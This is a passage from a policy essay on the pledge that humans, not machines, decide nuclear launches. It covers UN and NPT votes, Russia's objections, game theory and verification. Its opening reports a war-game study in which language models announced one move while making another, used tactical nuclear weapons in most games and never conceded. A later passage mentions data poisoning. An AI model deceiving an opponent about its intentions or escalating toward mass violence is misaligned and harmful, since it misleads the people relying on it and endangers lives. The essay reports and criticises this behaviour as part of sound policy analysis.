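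On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose its real one, which could be different. Its choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Some nuclear moves randomly became more aggressive than the model intended, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because random accidents escalated lesser attacks by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

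GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. That should worry anyone who wants a language model to advise a leader with six minutes to decide, because tests without time pressure could make the model look much safer than it is.

The simulations still provide little evidence of how a machine would handle a false alarm, because the models were managing a crisis between hostile states, not checking whether a satellite had malfunctioned. The rules also gave territory to the side that escalated further and ended the game when one side was far enough ahead, so escalating was often the way to win. This may partly explain why the models did not concede. No humans played the same games, so it is unclear whether people would have been more careful. However, Payne cites earlier research in which language models were more aggressive than human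 experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios are artificial, and that newer models may behave differently. He adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are a reason to keep these three models away from launch decisions and to be wary of their advice under a deadline, but they are not evidence about every possible launch system, many of which would not use a language model.

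### Did the alarms persuade governments?

Payne's study appeared years after the first pledges, so it cannot have caused them. The Petrov incident happened early enough to have influenced them, but the Soviet Union kept it secret, and it became public only in the 1990s, when a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned it in his memoirs. The Washington Post covered the story in 1999, and Forden and colleagues described it to engineers in 2000. The Woodstock Film Festival in New York showed a documentary about Petrov, *The Man Who Saved the World*, in October 2014. By the time governments began making the pledge in 2022, their officials could easily have known the story.

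The American alarms became public much sooner. Newspapers reported the November 1979 alarm within days, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Hart and Goldwater's report appeared in October 1980.

The best evidence that an alarm influenced officials comes from that period. In June 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, and concluded that "we must continue to place our confidence in the human element" of the warning system. Hart and Goldwater similarly wrote that Americans depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them". All three drew a lesson about human judgement directly from the false alarms. But Brown was defending an existing practice, as the word "continue" shows, and he was writing about the warning system, not about who may order a launch.

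There is little evidence that the alarms led governments to make the pledge. Journalists and campaigners do cite them. Arab News opened an article about AI in war with the Petrov story, and Kimball, who leads the Arms Control Association, marked the 40th anniversary of the 1979 alarm with an article on the danger of such failures. Governments have given few reasons for the pledge. The Lima sentence refers to no incident, and the risk Sullivan named was a failure by nuclear powers to agree on AI. The Pentagon's 2022 promise is more closely connected to the alarms, since it appeared in a paragraph about accidental nuclear war.

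The rule may also have seemed obvious for other reasons. The 2023 reconstruction of the June alarms suggests that people see the danger intuitively because they do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. People can have that intuition without having heard of Petrov. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* had also shown a machine destroying the world in 1964, well before the Petrov incident.

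China's change of mind between May and November 2024 is the hardest fact to explain by Cold War false alarms, because the Petrov story had been public for decades and nothing about it changed in those six months.

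## When states refused the rule or removed it from a text

If governments support the pledge because it requires little of them, their support should fall when a text requires more. It should fall most among the nuclear-armed states, since they would have to carry out the requirements. Four texts on military AI from 2023 to 2026 provide a rough test, because some states rejected each text or removed the nuclear rule from it.

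States may reject a text because it covers more of the launch process than the leader's decision, calls on governments to publish how they keep humans in control, or ties the rule to something they dislike, such as disarmament. They may also reject it for reasons that have little to do with what it would require of them, including who wrote it and where.

### Two declarations outside the United Nations

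In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the US State Department launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding commitments for other governments to endorse. One was to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had made almost exactly the same promise in 2022. In November 2023 the State Department issued a revised version, endorsed by several dozen states, that omitted the nuclear commitment.

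The United States had not changed its policy. The 2022 posture review still applied, and a year later Biden made the Lima statement with Xi. Neither version of the declaration explains the deletion, so any reason is a guess. The State Department may have wanted a document that every army could use. Most of the governments it was courting have no nuclear weapons, so the clause required nothing of them. Governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons may also have disliked signing a text about using them responsibly.

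If that guess is right, the case fits poorly with the explanation that states endorse the rule because it requires little of them. The United States could keep the promise without giving anything up, but including it in the declaration could still have discouraged other states from signing, even though they never had to keep the promise themselves.

The United States and China were not among the 45 endorsers of the outcome document from the A Coruña summit in February 2026. It is unclear whether that document kept the nuclear clause from the Seoul Blueprint, so we can't conclude that either country refused the clause. The United States almost certainly had another reason for not endorsing, because the Trump administration repeated the nuclear promise three months later.

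A Coruña is a better test of whether Washington objects to the UN or to what these texts contain. In the autumn of 2025, American diplomats told the First Committee that their government would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" but welcomed talks with other nations outside the UN (the United States' *Explanation of vote*). The REAIM summits are outside the UN, yet the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text either. Its reluctance seems to extend to multilateral texts on military AI both inside and outside the UN. The next summit, due in Nairobi in April according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, will be another test.

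### A demand that covers the whole command system

Resolution 80/23 asked for much more than the Lima sentence. Mexico proposed it, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows UN disarmament meetings. *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025), on the website fundsforNGOs, lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta alongside Mexico. None of these six countries has nuclear weapons.

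The text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and what the Assembly wants is in four operative paragraphs that follow a long preamble:

- Paragraph 1 demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".
- Paragraph 2 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell relevant forums how they are doing this, voluntarily and without harming national security.
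- Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

The demand in paragraph 1 covers the sensors and networks that Lima left out. The word "including" extends it beyond AI, so it would also cover an older automatic system with no software that learns from data.

Still, the Assembly did not ask anyone to remove AI from nuclear command. A state could use AI in all its early-warning sensors and comply, as long as people supervised it. For Britain and France the extra cost was smaller still, since their 2022 promise already covered much of the same ground. The Assembly noted that promise in the preamble and described it as their "long-standing policy". (It did not credit the United States, which had made the same promise with them, but it did mention Lima.)

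None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. All seven states that had made the pledge declined to support a resolution based on it, as would be expected if they had made the pledge because it required little of them.

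Other votes from the same session show how far the text's supporters differed from the usual supporters of nuclear disarmament. The figures are General Assembly totals from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain generally | 167 | 5 | 5 |
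| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | 135 | 11 | 33 |
| The treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Reducing nuclear danger | 117 | 50 | 11 |

Resolution 80/23 won almost exactly as many votes as the resolution on the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state rejects. We can't tell from the totals whether the same states voted for both, but RSIS notes that many of the 118 states that voted for Resolution 80/23 have long supported humanitarian approaches to disarmament. Human control of nuclear command seems to have attracted few supporters without that history.

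Only nine states voted against resolution 80/23, compared with 45 against the resolution on the prohibition treaty. Many governments that oppose a ban on nuclear weapons must therefore have been unwilling to vote against human control of them. Japan, an American ally, for example, voted against the prohibition treaty resolution in committee but abstained on 80/23.

The general resolution on military AI (top row) set up informal exchanges in Geneva. Five states opposed it: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained, so they can't have voted against 80/23 simply because they didn't want the UN to discuss military AI.

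Dislike of the UN better explains the American vote, though this explanation applies only to recent policy. The United States supported a similar general resolution in 2024, as the Arms Control Association points out, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it in committee that year (the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The Trump administration reversed the American position on the general resolution, so it would probably have opposed the nuclear one whatever the wording.

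### The reasons states gave for their votes

According to RSIS, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. China and Japan gave similar reasons for abstaining. Japan told the First Committee that the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities (the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript).

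The complaint has some basis. The Assembly warned in the preamble that AI could produce "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs" and so lead to accidental nuclear use. It mentioned opportunities, but mainly for verifying disarmament, and it said nothing about better early warning. Switzerland voted in favour but made much the same criticism. Its delegate said the text could have shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that one paragraph confused ordinary digital faults with faults specific to AI.

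However, a lack of praise for AI is a weak reason to vote against human control. A state that agreed with the demand but disliked the preamble could have abstained, as Japan did, or voted yes with reservations, as Switzerland did. It could also have asked for a separate vote on paragraph 1 and voted for it.

States asked for separate votes on other paragraphs, but apparently not on the demand for human control. Reaching Critical Will records one on the preamble's list of AI's flaws, which the Assembly kept by 104 votes to 7 with 47 abstentions. Another, on whether to return to the subject the next year, passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The nuclear-armed states may have wanted to avoid being seen to vote against human control, or for a demand made by states without nuclear weapons. They left no direct evidence of what they thought of the demand.

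The vote on paragraph 4 suggests that the resolution creates a burden separate from any limit on software. Once a subject is on the agenda, other states can ask each year what the nuclear-armed states have done about it. RSIS interprets the opposition of four of the five nuclear-weapon states as an attempt to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This seems to explain the British and French votes better than the scope of paragraph 1, which asked for little they had not already promised.

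Pakistan came closest to objecting to the burden of compliance. It complained that the resolution overlooked that nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. A country with a small arsenal and a larger rival next door has good reason to worry about disclosure, even though the Assembly made reporting voluntary. Pakistan also said that the resolution left out risks from AI beyond nuclear command, so it wanted a broader and more flexible text.

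The resolution's disarmament language probably also lost it some votes. The preamble opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and each of the first three operative paragraphs applies "pending" that elimination. A government that plans to keep its weapons indefinitely might reject a rule that describes them as temporary.

Mexico had already tried to address this objection. Egypt's delegate said the text had lost a considerable part of its ambition on disarmament during the negotiations, but the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". If disarmament language had been the main obstacle, removing much of it should have won over at least one of them. Mexico may have removed too little, but the states focused on the treatment of AI in their own explanations.

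The vote fits the explanation that states endorse the rule when doing so places little burden on them, provided that burden includes being answerable to other governments. The fit is weaker if we count only the limits that the text would place on a state's nuclear forces.

The subject was on the agenda in the autumn of 2026, but no resolution on nuclear command following up on paragraph 4 is known to have reached a vote by November. In the October debate, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control of military AI, and India restated its support for human decisions on nuclear use. PressAfrik reports that the United States considered the UN the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain.

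### How the rule left the 2026 treaty conference

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a conference about every five years to review how well the treaty is working. The eleventh took place in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. These conferences try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single determined state can get a sentence weakened or removed much more easily than it can in the General Assembly, where Russia was outvoted.

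The first draft of the 2026 document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures for reducing the risks from new technologies, including interference with communications and command systems. Both references were gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The revised text instead referred to discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, which is close to the balance that France, Britain, the United States and Japan had found missing from resolution 80/23.

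The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all backed some version of the human-control language, and Cambodia stressed that nobody can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia objected that the language was unnecessary, and it was dropped (Sethi and Samudra, *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, 2026).

Rauf (2026) reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. Rauf compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph and circulated the comparison to diplomats, so the claim deserves to be taken seriously. But Rauf also writes that Russia insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless", which suggests that Russia may at some point have been willing to accept a weaker sentence. The UN's account does not name the objector, and neither Rauf nor Sethi and Samudra quote the Russian statement.

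It is also unclear when the human-control language was removed. Rauf lists it among the things missing from the final version, circulated on the last day. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes two paragraphs dropped in the final round, apparently because of Russian objections, but those were about North Korea's nuclear programme and safety at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The human-control reference may have been removed earlier, or the change may have been too small for Flatoff and Kimball to mention.

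The conference failed over disputes unrelated to AI, mainly one about a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the document. Iran would not accept this, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus, so he never put the last draft to a decision. Since no document was adopted, the deleted sentence on human control would have had no effect even if it had stayed in.

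For the states other than Russia, the conference supports the explanation that states accept the principle when doing so requires little of them. The other four nuclear-weapon states had all declined to support resolution 80/23. None of them is reported to have objected in the spring to a document that referred to the same principle in softer terms and contained no request to report on command systems.

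The other four states' silence is ambiguous, though, because once Russia had objected, they could let the sentence be dropped without opposing it themselves. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, so they could coordinate when they wanted to. There is no evidence that they did so on AI.

The sentence did not have very determined defenders either. The American delegate said afterwards that his government had been "prepared to join" the consensus on the fourth revision, which no longer mentioned human control. The United States had restated the principle in its own report to the conference, and evidently saw it as American policy that did not need to be in a document signed by everyone else.

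Other contested language survived. The United States tried to remove support for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but the large majority of states that support the treaty prevented it. The sentence on human control could therefore have survived Russia's objection. Supporters of a text have to choose which deletions to resist, and they may have decided not to fight for a statement that most nuclear-armed states had already made elsewhere. If so, the rule's limited effect worked against it here by making the sentence easy to trade away.

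### Why Russia refused even modest wording

Russia's refusal is the hardest of these cases to explain. In 2026 Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. By accepting the reference in the treaty draft, it would have agreed to something similar, with no inspections or duty to publish anything. If the promise was as small a burden as it appeared, Russia should have accepted it.

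Russia's stated reasons do not resolve the puzzle. In 2025 it called it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. A few months later, at the treaty conference, it called the human-control language unnecessary. The two objections can be reconciled, but the first implies that there is something important to negotiate and the second that there is nothing to add.

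The objection that the rule was unnecessary is not convincing by itself either, because diplomatic documents often restate what everyone already accepts. The fourth revision kept the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states had affirmed in 2022. According to Rauf, Russia described the unadopted text as a "serious compromise" with a well-calibrated balance. Since Russia could tolerate one familiar principle, it must have had some further reason to reject another.

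General hostility to the UN does not explain Russia's position. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved Russia's own resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the text calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise it. The resolution expressly excludes military uses. Russia evidently accepts UN principles for AI when it has written them and they do not apply to its armed forces.

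This fits Russia's earlier behaviour. The United Nations reported that Russia opposed a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons because, Russia said, the text undermined the specialist group already discussing them in Geneva. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block its decisions, and a discussion limited to the five nuclear-weapon states would give Russia the same advantage. The preference for smaller forums explains Russia's vote on resolution 80/23 well, but it explains less about the treaty conference. Russia could also block consensus there, and all five nuclear-weapon states were present, although many states without nuclear weapons were too.

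Rivalry with the West must have affected the atmosphere, since Russia and European states argued about Ukraine throughout the conference and the best-known wording on human control comes from a paper by three of Russia's rivals. But supporters of the human-control language in New York included Indonesia, Mexico and the Non-Aligned Movement, so Russia was not simply rejecting a Western proposal. The disarmament language around the rule explains Russia's objection even less well, because the nuclear-weapon states had already diluted much of it by the fourth revision. Russia itself had asked to replace "total elimination" with "ultimate and complete elimination".

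Russia also objected to much besides AI, including language on North Korea, the Zaporizhzhia plant and the norm against nuclear testing. A delegation cutting commitments throughout a document may remove a sentence on AI without having any special plan for AI. China's refusal before Lima may have had a similar cause.

More worryingly, the promise may be difficult for Russia to make. If the officers who run Perimeter, the Soviet-era launch system, have little freedom to refuse, Russia would not meet a clear rule on human control. Even if they are free to refuse, the rule would give other governments a reason to ask about the officers.

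This possibility would make Russia's refusal consistent with the explanation that states endorse the rule when they have little to give up, since Russia would have more to give up. But nobody outside the Russian government can check it, and it is too convenient to rely on. If every refusal counts as evidence that a state secretly had more to give up, no refusal could count against the explanation.

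In another interpretation, Sethi and Samudra argue that nuclear-armed states want to leave the question of human responsibility for nuclear use open as a bargaining chip. Even a promise that is easy to keep can be worth withholding if other governments want it enough to offer something in return. Russia might prefer to save the promise for talks with Washington, since New START is gone and no successor has been agreed.

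The bargaining-chip explanation doesn't hold for nuclear-armed states in general, because the United States repeated its commitment in the same month and asked for nothing in exchange. It is more plausible for Russia, but there is no sign that Russia has said what it wants in return. The commitment is also less useful in a negotiation if the state offering it has already said publicly that humans play the decisive role.

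The most likely explanation is that Russia does not want a large group of states setting expectations for its nuclear command and saw little reason to concede the point without getting something in return. The evidence is Russia's behaviour across several texts rather than its diplomats' statements in New York. A joint statement with the United States, or with the other four nuclear-weapon states, would be a better test. If Russia accepted the Lima sentence in such a statement, its earlier objection was probably to the forum. If it refused even in private talks between nuclear powers, a hidden reason such as Perimeter would become much more likely.

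## Does a low cost make the pledge weak?

A sceptic can argue that the pledge has no effect on what any government does. The states that made it had no known plan to let machines order a launch, so they didn't have to change anything. That they have kept it therefore doesn't show that they would keep it if it became inconvenient. The pledge was also so easy to make that a government secretly planning to automate launch would have made it too.

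Most of this is right, at least for now, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A government's promise can change what other governments expect it to do, and those expectations can affect how they act.

### Depth, and what compliance can prove

In the early 1990s, some scholars argued that states mostly keep their treaties without much threat of punishment, and that future treaties could rely on the same goodwill. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that good compliance may show only that the treaties were easy to keep.

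They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears few mistakes in either. But orchestras choose what they play, and the ones with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

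The difficulty of an agreement, in this sense, is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and plans to keep 300. A limit of 200 has a depth of 100, because the state must scrap 100 warheads. A limit of 500 has no depth, because the state will comply fully without changing what it does, as long as its plans stay below the limit.

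Some well-known arms agreements were close to that. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of intercontinental missile launchers. Downs and colleagues point out that the Americans were building none at the time and that the Soviets could finish those they had started. The later START agreements cut the missiles and bombers they covered by about 30% and the warheads by 40%. But it is hard to know how much credit the agreements deserve, because the Soviet Union, which might have kept those weapons, had collapsed.

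Nobody can observe what a state would have done without an agreement, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the agreement was signed, or from the trend before that. On either estimate, the pledge's depth was about zero for the United States and probably for China. It might have been greater for Russia because of Perimeter.

This argument only partly supports the sceptic. Downs and colleagues objected to treating shallow agreements as evidence that demanding ones would also hold without punishment, not to shallow agreements themselves. Their reasoning also applies to a particular kind of problem, in which each state gains by cheating while the others comply. Tariffs are their main example. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and a threat to restore those tariffs for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. Even a threat to restore them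 permanently could not protect a cut of more than about 37%.

An agreement can hold without threats if no state wants to cheat on a partner that complies. The strength of the pledge therefore depends partly on whether a state would gain by automating its launch decision while its rival kept humans in charge.

### When cheap talk can help

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. The Lima sentence nearly fits this definition. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such statements can still matter because people act on what they hear. For example, two colleagues who want to eat together can agree on a restaurant and both go there without signing anything.

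Suppose two rival nuclear-armed states must each choose whether to keep humans in control of launch or automate it. The numbers in the table are invented. The first number in each cell measures how well the outcome suits state A, and the second measures how well it suits state B.

| | B keeps humans | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

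Each state does best if both keep humans in control. If both automate, neither gains an advantage and both risk an accidental war. A state that automates alone can frighten its rival but still risks an accident, so its payoff is 3 and its rival's is 0.

If A is sure that B will keep humans, A should do the same, because 4 is better than 3. If A is sure that B will automate, A should automate too, because 2 is better than 0. A state in this position may automate because it fears the other will, even though it doesn't want to cheat.

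Keeping humans is better for A on average if A thinks the probability that B keeps them is above two-thirds. If that probability is *p*, keeping humans is worth 4*p* to A on average, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. At 60% confidence, A expects 2.4 from keeping humans and 2.6 from automating, so it automates. At 70%, it expects 2.8 and 2.7, so it keeps humans. A promise from B that raised A's confidence from 60% to 70% would change A's decision, even if B had never planned to automate and gave up nothing by promising.

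In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this kind of reasoning. If B secretly means to automate, it still wants A to keep humans in control, because B then gets 3 instead of 2. So B would promise to keep humans in control whether or not it meant to do so, and A learns nothing from the promise.

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that a believable promise might have. A promise is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true. A promise to keep humans in control is self-committing, because a state that expects its rival to keep humans in control does better by doing the same. But it isn't self-signaling because, by Aumann's reasoning, a state that planned to break the promise would still want its rival to believe it.

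Farrell and Rabin accept that the objection has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. In their example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, or rabbits alone. They also consider two firms that would both profit from restricting output. An invitation to collude is open to the same objection, because a firm wants its competitor to cut back regardless of what it plans to do itself. Yet antitrust law discourages such invitations, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support the law.

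Some evidence supports this hunch but doesn't prove it. The game above gives another reason to take it seriously. A state that lies successfully gets 3, but it would have got 4 by keeping its word. Lying therefore makes sense only for a state that doubts it will be believed, or that fears its rival will automate anyway. Nuclear rivals do have such doubts. A promise could plausibly sway a government that was already close to trusting its rival, but probably not one that expected its rival to automate.

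If the 3 is changed to a 5, a state does better by automating alone than by joining in mutual restraint. Automating now gives A 5 instead of 4 if B keeps humans in control, and 2 instead of 0 if B automates. A should therefore automate whatever it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talk no longer helps, because A would automate even if it fully believed B's promise to keep humans in control.

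A threat to retaliate might deter cheating even though talk can't. If the two states face the same choice every year and B automates in response to A's cheating, A gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 every year after that. The threat works only if B finds out about the cheating, because otherwise A gains 1 every year.

It is unclear which version is closer to reality, and the answer may differ between countries. The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a country that automated alone would gain a modest advantage in coercion, but it would also risk an accident. For a country with submarines at sea, 3 therefore looks more plausible than 5 as the value of automating alone. Even the 0 for being the only side to keep humans may be too low for the United States, which has known about Perimeter since the 1990s without building a counterpart. If that outcome were worth 3 to the Americans,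 they would keep humans whatever Russia or China did, and their promise would mainly serve to reassure rivals. For a state that feared losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike, the value of automating alone could be much closer to 5.

### How strong a norm is it?

A promise can also gain strength by becoming a norm that many governments share. In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) judged norms by their specificity (how clearly they define what states may and may not do), durability (how long they have lasted and how well they have survived challenges) and concordance (how widely governments accept them in their diplomacy and treaties).

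The pledge is specific about the central act. A machine that ordered a launch would break it. But no government has defined human control.

The newest American and Chinese understanding is vaguer still. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The wording covers far more than nuclear weapons but doesn't mention them. It also leaves "major" undefined, and "involved" doesn't require control, since an officer who only types in a target's coordinates is involved in the operation. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Arms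 Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

There is little evidence about whether the pledge will last, because it is recent. The United States, Britain and France made their version in 2022, and the Lima sentence dates from 2024. The American commitment has survived a change of president and party. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* adds that the Trump administration has not rescinded Biden's Political Declaration on military AI, but that is weak evidence about the pledge because the State Department removed the nuclear clause from the declaration in 2023.

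No state is known to have broken the pledge, but none is known to have been seriously tempted to, so the record so far doesn't show whether the norm is durable or fragile.

The pledge's best result is agreement among nuclear-armed states, although even that is mixed. Seven of the nine accept the principle in some form. In a follow-up interview in 2026, specialists who had written about AI and nuclear command for War on the Rocks saw "modest progress" towards such agreement and cited China's statement with the United States. But no single text has the support of all seven, and they have declined to support several that included the principle.

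The Shenzhen meeting may even have weakened the agreement between the United States and China. In Lima, the two governments published almost the same sentence. In Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a proposal about AI in general rather than an agreement about military decisions. Unless Beijing confirms Bessent's version, American officials who want to hold China to a promise about nuclear weapons would do better to quote the Lima statement.

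A good score on these tests would not guarantee restraint. Legro studied limits on warfare that governments had negotiated before the Second World War. One prohibited submarines from sinking merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. It was specific and widely accepted, yet Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned it during the war. Legro found that military culture, meaning each armed force's settled beliefs about how to fight, explained restraint better than the strength of the norms did.

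If that is also true of nuclear command, officers' habits may protect human control more than any diplomatic statement. General Kehler, for example, holds that whoever takes the president's call has a duty to ask questions. Outsiders know much less about the habits of Chinese and Russian officers. A military could gradually lose these habits by training officers to trust their software, even if its government never broke the pledge.

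### Nobody can inspect the software

Countries can use satellites to count each other's missile silos, but not to tell whether a person or a program gives the launch order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have "no means of verification of human control" over each other's nuclear weapons.

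Inspectors couldn't verify the pledge even with access to a command bunker. They could see an officer at a console but not whether the officer was free to refuse. No government would willingly show an adversary its code, and even if inspectors could read it, the government might replace it the next day. Proving compliance would therefore be almost as hard for an honest state as faking it would be for a dishonest one.

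How much this matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating. In the version of the game where automating alone is worth 3, A only has to be more than two-thirds confident that B is keeping humans in control. Indirect evidence, such as how B trains its crews, what its forces practise in exercises, and whether its weapons could survive an attack, might be enough. If automating alone is worth 5, only the fear of being caught can restrain B, and that fear is weak without inspection. Inspection matters most for a system that a state builds quietly for retaliation, since a state that automated to coerce its rival would have to announce it.

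The Arms Control Association suggests that military officials should report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors should check their practices. The officials' own reports would be more unverified claims, although false details are harder to keep consistent than a single false sentence. Audits would be better evidence, and secrecy doesn't always prevent them. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, auditors working for the US Congress examined NORAD's computers and published their findings. But it is much harder to imagine the US government trusting the conclusions of an auditor in China or Russia.

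The association also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This may be its most useful suggestion for making the pledge believable, even though it doesn't involve inspecting software. A state that can wait before retaliating gains little from a machine that launches within minutes, so its rivals have more reason to believe that a human is in charge.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If officials could use it for nuclear matters, one government could ask the other about a suspicious event but would still have no way to check the answer.

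### What a narrow promise leaves out

Many specialists worry less about a machine ordering a launch than about a leader ordering one because of what a machine reported. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, notes that most people think of the first danger, and that it is the one Biden and Xi addressed. An article in War on the Rocks argued that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, named after the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch.

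AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to hand the launch decision to a machine. On this view, the pledge guards against an unlikely danger, while AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war themselves. AI can drive an arms race, lead governments to misjudge one another, and speed up events until nobody has time to think.

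The pledge in its Lima form does not address the dangers of AI that informs leaders, which can arise even when the AI seems to be working well. For example, software might combine satellite images, intercepted messages and troop movements into a single map. A leader looking at separate reports might notice that they conflict, but the map could hide the conflict and give the leader false confidence. An enemy might also corrupt the software's training data, which is called data poisoning. Shanahan warns that failures could compound across connected systems, and that no current simulation can capture all of nuclear command during a real crisis.

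The more serious objection is that a narrow pledge makes the other dangers worse by giving officials an excuse to neglect them. A general asked about AI in early warning can answer that a human will always make the decision. Diplomats can report that they have dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, and move on to something else. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), published four days before the Lima statement, criticized the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI for not adequately addressing decision-support software.

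Congress put reassurance about launch and enthusiasm for other uses of AI in the same section of its 2024 law, which is some evidence that the two go together. But this doesn't show that one led to the other. Armed forces wanted AI to process sensor data before any government made the pledge, and they would presumably want it without the pledge. No government is known to have adopted a dangerous warning system because it had promised that a human would decide.

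Once a government has accepted that a human must control the decision, critics can also ask what that person knows, how much time there is, and whether anyone can explain the computer's conclusion. A government that answered "a human will press the button" would be admitting that it meant very little by "control". The American, British and French text of 2022 shows that a state can accept a broader promise.

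The objection is a good reason to go further than the Lima pledge, but it does little to show that the two presidents should have said nothing. It would become much stronger if officials began citing the pledge to block limits on AI in early warning.

### The promise may not stay cheap

The sceptic's argument applies to the pledge at the time states made it. A treaty limit of 500 warheads requires no change from a state that plans to have 300, but if the state later wants 600, the unchanged limit requires it to have 100 fewer than it wants.

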